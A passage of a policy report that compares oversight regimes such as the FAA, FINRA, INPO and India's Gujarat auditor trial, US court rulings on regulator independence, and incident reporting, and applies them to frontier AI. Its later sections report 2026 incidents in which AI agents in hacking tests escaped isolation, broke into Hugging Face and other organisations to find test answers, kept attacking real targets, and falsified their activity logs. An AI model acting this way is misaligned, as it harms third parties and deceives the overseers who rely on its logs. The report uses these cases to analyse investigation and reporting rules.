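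Some of this was fraud rather than capture. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS. But the deception was much easier because the FAA had so few of its own people close to the work.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts for it and assign that employee an adviser from its own staff. Company managers who interfere with these employees face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, and the FAA can no longer give its staff bonuses for meeting a manufacturer's schedule.

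The law helped with only part of the problem. An expert panel it created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against these employees, but that managers could still punish them through their pay and layoff ranking. A month earlier, the cover over an unused exit had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX over Oregon because Boeing had left out four bolts at its factory. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its factory workers, and said that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed. Congress had concentrated on how the FAA approves designs, but this failure happened in manufacturing.

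Thomas's plan to license safety officers at each AI company has a similar weakness. The officers would have better protection than Boeing's employees had in 2012, but an AI company would still decide their salaries and promotions. Outside examiners should therefore repeat some of the tests that the officers sign off on, and companies should have to justify dismissing or demoting an officer.

### Brokers and bond ratings

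FINRA's record is mixed. It bars or suspends several hundred brokers a year, but Kahn reports that whistleblowers accuse it of doing little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, says the fines are so low that some big brokerages would rather pay one occasionally than pay to comply. FINRA's largest penalty ever, imposed on the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was about $70 million including compensation, which was under 4% of Robinhood's revenue of about $1.8 billion that year.

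FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify based on public information about complaints, violations and staff who had come from expelled firms. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, who benefit when FINRA looks weak. The rule also gives a firm one chance to escape the label by cutting staff, which may explain part of the result, but labelling none of the 13 is still a poor start.

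In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those were working in the industry again within a year. The data came from FINRA's own public records, so FINRA evidently collects good information about bad advisers but still lets many of them continue working.

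Credit-rating agencies had a more direct conflict of interest, because a company selling a bond could ask several of them for an opinion, then pay whichever gave the most favorable one. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

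The agencies also used bad models and assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country, so those figures don't prove that the fees were to blame. A change in the 1970s gives better evidence. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compared 797 corporate bonds that both agencies had rated. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while it charged investors, but the difference disappeared once both agencies charged issuers.

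### The nuclear operators' own inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows that an industry can inspect itself strictly. American power companies founded it in 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team of around 20 people spends roughly two weeks at each plant. Some team members work at other companies' plants, so they can recognize a badly run control room. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5.

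The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare at a yearly meeting, in front of their peers. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes the embarrassment this caused. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. Federal law can also charge each owner more than $150 million per reactor after a major accident at somebody else's plant. The industry's insurer has used INPO's grades in setting premiums.

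Embarrassment was not always enough, and INPO sometimes needed a government agency with the power to close a plant. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives soon left.

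American reactors have become much more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the commission also tightened its rules over the same period, and competition gave owners a reason to keep their plants running. Peer inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor, despite years of inspections by both INPO and the commission.

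AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's incentives, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. But the power companies that founded INPO mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic, by contrast, would see valuable secrets. AI companies also don't share liability as reactor owners do. SAFA, the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would lack the government backing that finally brought change at the Peach Bottom plant.

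### The Gujarat experiment

Most of this evidence comes from comparing industries that differ in many ways. A two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested directly whether auditors become more honest when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

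Gujarat already required polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The trial covered 473 factories. A randomly chosen half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- The regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of negotiating one with the factory.
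- Independent engineers went back and repeated a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so the auditors were evidently writing down whatever number would pass.

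Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. The drop in pollution is the more impressive result because it means that honest reports also changed how the factories behaved.

The trial has two main limits. It made several changes at once, and the fixed fee was higher than most factories had been paying, so nobody can say exactly how much each change mattered. It also depended on a regulator that could punish a factory after a bad report. Even so, it is the best evidence available on how to pay auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

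### The auditors AI companies will hire

The six companies in the White House accord will each choose and pay their own external auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The pledges are voluntary, as Stan notes, so no regulator would have a legal duty to act if an auditor found something alarming.

AI auditors may be better than Gujarat's, because only a few firms can do this work, they care about their reputations among researchers, and journalists will read anything they publish. But the credit rating agencies also cared about their reputations, and people relied on triple-A ratings for years before finding out how unreliable they were. A bad AI audit might go unnoticed for just as long.

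The government or SAFA could copy most of the Gujarat system cheaply. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and a neutral office could draw lots to decide which auditor went where. A second team would then repeat some of the checks. If it repeated a random 20% of them, an auditor who had falsified ten findings would escape with a probability of:

0.8^10 ≈ 11%

Random assignment would achieve less with six companies and a few auditors than it did with hundreds of factories, because an auditor would expect to audit the same company again. Repeat checks would also be harder, since two teams of AI testers may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, while engineers who measure the same chimney can compare numbers. The checks should therefore focus on facts that a second team can confirm, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, or whether its monitoring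 covered every internal model.

The House FRONTIER Act is only a partial improvement because each developer would still hire its own government-licensed assessor. Congress could fix that by having the Commerce Department assign assessors.

### What the Supreme Court left of independence

Lawmakers used to protect American regulators from politicians mainly by limiting the president's power to fire them. The Supreme Court removed most of that protection on 29 June 2026.

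The case began in March 2025, when President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. He told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump did not accuse them of any of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

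In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the limit was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. Anyone else who uses that power does so on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the commission on the theory that its work was not really executive.

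Roberts identified three kinds of executive power at the commission: writing rules with the force of law, investigating companies and deciding cases against them, and suing them in court. Any agency that could license a frontier model, set binding safety standards or fine a developer would use at least one of these powers. The Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power, but it contrasted the power to sue with powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which might serve only to help Congress make laws. A body that investigated AI accidents and published its findings might therefore still get some protection, but one that could stop a model's release almost certainly would not.

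Roberts also argued on democratic grounds that independent agencies are free of the president's control but still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over them instead, and that voters no longer know whom to blame. This argument deserves some weight for frontier AI, where a single decision could affect the whole country. The three dissenting justices replied that the Court was unsettling more than a century of law and practice and would cause chaos. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now fire the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. It is unclear whether the president can directly fire lower-ranking officials, who could include an AI agency's chief examiner.

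The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far. Trump had tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over an accusation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that she could stay in office while she fights the dismissal, because the president had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. The majority upheld the governors' protection because the founding generation had also kept its national banks out of presidential control. An AI regulator has no similar predecessor from the 1790s to support such protection.

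Congress can't avoid the problem by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the Court ruled out giving the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". A plan like ARI's, which copies the Fed's use of resident examiners, can't give them the same protection from politicians.

Congress still has some weaker tools, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present or more than a bare majority of votes. Suppose a five-member AI commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to block a model. The president can't use the commission against a disfavoured company without persuading someone from the other party. But the president could fire both opposition members, leaving too few commissioners to block anything. If the law instead required four votes to approve a model, firing them would stop every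 release in the country.

The first version would stop a president from misusing the commission to block a company, but it would also let a president who dislikes regulation disable the commission. The second would give that president's opponents a reason to compromise, but it would put the whole industry at risk during any political fight.

Sunstein suggests that a president might publicly promise to respect the independence of an AI commission. He admits that nobody could enforce the promise. It might still be worth having, since breaking it would be embarrassing, but a later president could decline to repeat it.

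American proposals can no longer make a regulator independent by barring the president from firing its leaders. They can still give the agency its own budget and require it to publish its reasons, follow fixed procedures and defend its decisions in court. These measures are useful, but they don't stop a president from replacing an official for making a decision the president dislikes.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

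Opponents of licensing fear that a president would use it to punish companies. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of that fear, although it involved military purchasing powers, not licensing.

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

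On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He was threatening to treat the company either as essential or as a danger to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

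The Pentagon used two laws to label Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. According to Anthropic's brief to the other court (Anthropic, 2026), the San Francisco court temporarily blocked the first label on 26 March. On 27 August the San Francisco court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The judge wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Government lawyers had also backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could secretly get into its models once the military was using them.

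The appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the opposite view of the second label. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a war, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September it upheld the label two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had good enough grounds to see Claude as a security risk under that law, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

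On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

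The fear of punishment looks well founded, with some qualifications. The Pentagon may choose its suppliers, as the San Francisco judge accepted, and a military understandably objects to a supplier that limits how it fights. The courts also quickly removed the broadest part of the ban. The remaining label covers the military's own use of Claude and contractors' work for the Pentagon, and does not apply to Anthropic's other customers.

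The case is still discouraging for anyone designing a regulator. Anthropic had to win in both courts to clear its name. A week after the San Francisco ruling, Under Secretary Emil Michael announced that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Michael, who had written the four-page memo, is now also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the December audit deadlines with Anthropic and the other five companies. Even if he treats them all fairly, Anthropic has reason to wonder what he would do with an unfavourable audit.

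A law on frontier models could reduce this risk by giving a company notice and a chance to respond before an order takes effect, except in a real emergency, and by sending every challenge to one court. Judges will probably still defer to officials who cite national security, which is another reason to limit the law to named dangers.

### A private board, Britain and the EU

The Supreme Court's ruling does not cover the private board that Thomas proposes. Its members would serve terms longer than a president's, and only the board could remove them.

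The protection might not survive a lawsuit. In 2024, the same Washington appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court found that FINRA, a private body, was probably using government power without enough supervision. A private AI body that suspended a model on its own authority would face the same objection, so the supervising agency, and through it the president, would probably need the final word.

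British law still allows the protections that American agencies have lost. The government usually appoints the head of a regulator for a fixed term, and the law often limits dismissal to grounds such as incapacity or misbehaviour. But ministers can apply pressure in other ways. In January 2025, the chair of the competition regulator, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down after ministers decided that he was not doing enough for economic growth. They chose a former head of Amazon's British business as interim chair, although the regulator polices large technology companies. The AI Security Institute has even less protection because it is part of a government department.

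The EU can protect a regulator more firmly, because national politicians can't easily change EU law. That law requires data-protection authorities to have complete independence, and in 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary broke this rule by ending its data-protection commissioner's term early. Frontier models fall instead under the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Commissioners may not take instructions from governments, but the Commission also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States. In September 2025, it delayed a €2.95 billion fine against Google for several days after its own trade commissioner raised concerns, then imposed it. A separate AI agency would be less exposed to such bargaining.

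| Body | Who can remove its leaders | How politicians could still influence it | Main risk from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private US board (Thomas's design) | Only the board | Through the supervising agency's vetoes and appeals | Industry members help choose the independent ones |
| US agency | The president, at will | By firing or threatening to fire them | Dependence on companies' expertise |
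| British statutory regulator | Ministers, on limited grounds | Through appointments, pressure to resign and new laws | Ministers who want investment |
| European Commission | Its president can make a commissioner resign; Parliament can remove the whole Commission | Through trade and industrial policy | Lobbying and reliance on a few contractors |

The private board is the best protected from a president but the most exposed to the companies it regulates, while a US agency has the opposite problem. The choice depends partly on which kind of failure would be harder to notice. Anthropic could go to court the same week the government punished it, and the case was widely reported. Boeing's employees kept quiet about the simulator test for years, and the public found out only after 346 people had died. That is a good reason to put more effort into protecting examiners from companies and to rely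 on courts and publicity to restrain presidents, even though the courts have so far given Anthropic only half of what it asked for.

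## Have sandboxes and accident investigation made products safer?

Even an independent examiner can report only the problems that someone has thought to look for, and many dangers appear only once people are using a product. Sandboxes and accident investigation are two ways to learn from these failures: a sandbox keeps them small by limiting the number of customers, and an investigator studies the ones that happen anyway. There is good evidence that sandboxes help start-ups raise money, but hardly any that they protect customers. Flying has become far safer during five decades of accident investigation, though investigation accounts for only part of the improvement.

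### What the FCA counted

In the first two rounds of the British financial sandbox, 146 firms applied, 50 were accepted and 41 tested a product, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). The FCA (2026) later gave the number accepted as 55. In the first round, 75% of the accepted firms finished their trials. About 90% of those that finished were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% attracted investment during or after the trial. Only 18 firms finished, so these last two percentages come from a small sample.

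The FCA also reported that every trial had followed its standard safeguards, and it added others where it saw a particular risk. For example, qualified advisers checked the advice that software gave, and firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. One such firm moved money from Britain to South Africa in under an hour, more cheaply than any competitor it checked, but the trials also showed that swings in a currency's value could make these services unreliable.

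However, none of the FCA's indicators of success counts customers who lost money, or compares complaints about sandbox firms with complaints about similar firms outside the sandbox. Firms' compliance with the safeguards doesn't show that customers were safer as a result. The one firm that closed its trial early did so because too few people wanted the product.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied the effect on investment more rigorously in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024). After entering the sandbox, firms raised 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. If a similar firm outside the sandbox had a 10% chance of raising money in a given quarter, a sandbox firm would have a 15% chance.

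An earlier version of the study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, compared these firms with others that did not enter. But the FCA chooses promising firms, which investors might have backed anyway. Cornelli and colleagues therefore also compared firms that entered at different times. A firm that entered in 2018 is a fairer comparison for one that entered in 2016, because the FCA eventually accepted both. The results were similar. This second comparison removes much of the bias but perhaps not all, since a firm may apply just when it is ready to grow.

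Sandbox firms were also more likely to stay in business and to obtain patents. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found signs that the benefits spread to other financial technology firms.

Firms want to take part. Applications rose from 52 in the previous year to 142 in 2025/26, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*, and a new sandbox for AI products attracted 132 applications and supported 23 firms. But all these figures measure entry and investment, not harm. Investors might put more money into a risky firm because the regulator's involvement made it look safe.

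### The few sandboxes that looked for harm

Utah's sandbox for legal services comes closest to measuring harm. Since 2020 the state's Supreme Court has let approved companies offer legal help in ways the usual rules forbid, such as through software or under owners who aren't lawyers. The companies report how many services they provide and what complaints they get. They have reported roughly one complaint of harm for every few thousand services.

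The low complaint rate doesn't establish that the services are safe, because clients often can't tell bad legal advice from good. A mistake in a will may not come to light until the client dies. There is also no good figure for ordinary lawyers to compare the rate with, because bar associations don't usually count complaints per service. Despite the low rate, the court narrowed the scheme in 2024 to companies that reach people whom lawyers serve poorly.

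Britain's medicines regulator chose five AI medical products for its AI Airlock pilot in December 2024. The trials dealt with practical safety questions, such as how to detect invented statements in software-drafted reports for doctors, and how to notice when a product's performance declines during use in a hospital. Much of the work used simulations or existing data, so it could not show whether patients suffered less harm. The regulator published what it learned, which makes the pilot more useful to other companies than a confidential trial would have been.

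Spain ran a pilot AI sandbox before the EU's AI Act required one. It selected 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and that December the Spanish AI agency published 16 guides, based partly on the pilot, on how to comply with the Act. The guides should save other companies time, but there is no outcome data on the 12 systems.

Sandboxes have sometimes led to new rules. Malaysia's central bank let money-transfer firms try checking customers' identities online, then issued rules that allowed the practice more widely. In Utah, the AI office's study of mental health chatbots led to a 2025 law that requires them to disclose that they aren't human and restricts what companies can do with users' data. The law came only months after the office signed its first trial agreement, with a company developing a mental health app for teenagers, so it was probably based more on the office's research than on trial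 results. Nobody has shown that the new rules in either place made customers safer.

### How the NTSB investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated American transport accidents since 1967. When an airliner crashes, a team travels to the site within hours and takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. The board can demand documents and testimony, so it doesn't depend on the airline's voluntary cooperation.

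The airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union usually join the investigation because they know the aircraft best. They must send technical staff rather than lawyers or insurers. They help establish the facts but take no part in writing the board's analysis. The board then votes on the probable cause and on its recommendations, and publishes both.

Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute the wording of its reports. The FAA can still punish an airline, victims can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring charges, but they have to make their own case.

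Accident investigation can find the cause of a crash and lead to safety rules, but the rules can take years. In 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile. Investigators recovered most of the aircraft from the sea, reassembled a large part of it and concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, probably because of an electrical fault. Within months of the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board urged the FAA to make fuel tanks less explosive. The FAA did not finish a rule requiring this until 2008.

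The board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and the recipients have adopted about four in five, which is impressive for a body that can't compel anyone to act. But the figure counts minor changes the same as major ones, and adoption can take decades. From 1970 the board urged railways to install systems that automatically stop a train when its driver misses a signal. Congress made them compulsory in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

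### Reporting a near miss

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, grew out of that crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names and warns the rest of the industry. NASA runs the system because pilots distrusted an earlier one that reported to the FAA, the agency that could take away their licences.

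A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way. The protection has limits:

- The mistake must have been unintentional.
- It must not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule. This gives honest people a good reason to report without protecting reckless ones.

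The system has received more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year. They show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often, because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that it has become more dangerous or that its controllers now report more of the problems they see.

### Why flying became safer

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that the worldwide risk of dying on a passenger flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. From February 2009 until January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

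The NTSB and the reporting system don't account for all of this improvement. Jet engines became more reliable, pilots got better simulators, and new equipment warned them about nearby mountains and other aircraft. Regulators made much of that equipment compulsory. The causes are hard to separate because regulators often acted in response to accident reports, and no comparable country has had modern aviation without accident investigators.

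Private flying in the United States is a rough comparison, because the same board investigates its accidents and its pilots can use the same reporting system. Yet private flying has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, and the rate has fallen much more slowly than the airlines' rate. Private planes are older and simpler, and many of their pilots fly only occasionally, but the difference still suggests that finding a cause isn't enough unless someone has the money and the obligation to fix it, as airlines do.

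*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, used records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines learn from failures. Airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents. They also became safer after near misses that had plainly been dangerous, but not after near misses that had seemed harmless at the time.

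In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that FAA data from October 2021 to December 2024 contained 15,214 cases of airliners and helicopters coming close to each other around the airport, 85 of them extremely close. The FAA had years of this data but had not moved the helicopter route.

### The AI agents that got out

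AI also had a series of near misses in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company tested several models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got around the restrictions, set up an improvised message board and shared what they found. In July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and into OpenAI's own research network.

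The models were looking for answers to the test. They had been given 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Many models already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that it wouldn't count. OpenAI concluded that it needed to train models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It also found that the software and instructions it gives ChatGPT's customers, which it had left out of the test, could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely.

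The damage was limited, but the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described a separate incident the day before it announced its role in the breach. In that incident, a model left its test environment and posted to a public website.

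OpenAI's warning didn't reach the people who needed it, much as United's hadn't in 1974. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI's system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The company thinks the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

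Anthropic started looking for similar incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff and an outside partner reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the models connected to the internet. An older model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped.

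Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The public would probably never have heard about those incidents if Anthropic had not decided to look for them and publish the results.

### Who investigated

The companies mostly investigated themselves. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour. The research groups did valuable work, but no NTSB investigator would accept the restrictions they worked under. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen odd behaviour in May. They also agreed not to judge OpenAI's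 safeguards, the extent of its security failures or its response, which are the matters a regulator would most want to understand.

OpenAI answered some of them by publishing the warnings it had missed. Companies deserve credit for such candour. Anthropic says it approached its own incidents as a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for causes without blaming individuals. But a company that investigates itself can choose which causes to publish. An AI version of the NTSB could let the company's engineers help establish the facts and still decide for itself how far back to investigate.

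Other officials tried to hold someone responsible. A group of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

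A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it wouldn't volunteer. It might also lead other developers to look less hard for incidents or to describe them less fully. That risk is greater for incidents like Anthropic's, which the victims hadn't noticed, than for the attack on Hugging Face, which was already public.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. This was the first real test of the enforcement powers the Commission gained in August.

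Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies as of 6 December. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had broken into any organisations based in the EU.

The Commission may not have the power to act. The AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. The Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess the risks properly during internal research. It may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but agents running on Sol also took part, and OpenAI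 had already released Sol to the public.

If the exemption covers these incidents, the EU's rules have the same gap as any law that applies only when a company releases a model. If it doesn't, developers will have to meet EU obligations while they are still experimenting, and some may move their riskiest tests outside the Commission's jurisdiction.

### What developers have to report

California's frontier AI law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it didn't cover the year's best-known incident, the OpenAI hack. A state emergency official told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

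Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack meets all these conditions, especially the last.

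The definition of a reportable incident requires a developer to know too much before it reports anything. In late August, more than two weeks after the California hearing, METR published evidence that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving the developer. The evidence might not have changed the state's decision, because the other conditions would still apply, but it shows that officials may need an investigation to learn whether an incident was reportable.

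| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What it must contain | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same | Timeline, harm, chain of events, the model's role, fixes and root cause |

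The EU's requirements are much closer to an accident investigation. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that the developer must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Although the Code is voluntary, the AI Act itself requires developers to report serious incidents. The Commission has said that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

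California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will be a small test of California's approach. If it leaves out all the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, it will be of little use to anyone trying to learn from them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, which it originally opposed. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected behaviour and security failures, including those involving unreleased models, before anyone gets hurt. Officials could demand more detail and adjust the list of reportable events as the technology changes. To keep costs down, developers could send a short notice at first and report minor events in batches.

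Aviation's example is a reason to add limited immunity. A developer that promptly reported an accidental escape could avoid a fine for it, as long as it had not ignored earlier warnings or hidden anything. The victims could still sue. OpenAI might not have qualified, which seems right, because its staff had seen signs of trouble in May.

Anonymity would be harder to copy. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so NASA can remove a name from a report and publish the lesson. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and outsiders could often guess which one a report was about. A confidential channel for individual employees would be more practical. California already bans retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, according to the National Law Review.

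### Failures small enough to learn from

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can study what went wrong. An airline crash kills at most a few hundred people and leaves wreckage to examine, and the industry usually has time to fix the fault before it causes another crash, though it did not do so before the second 737 MAX crash. A frontier model that helped someone release a pathogen, or copied itself beyond anyone's control, might leave no chance to apply what was learned.

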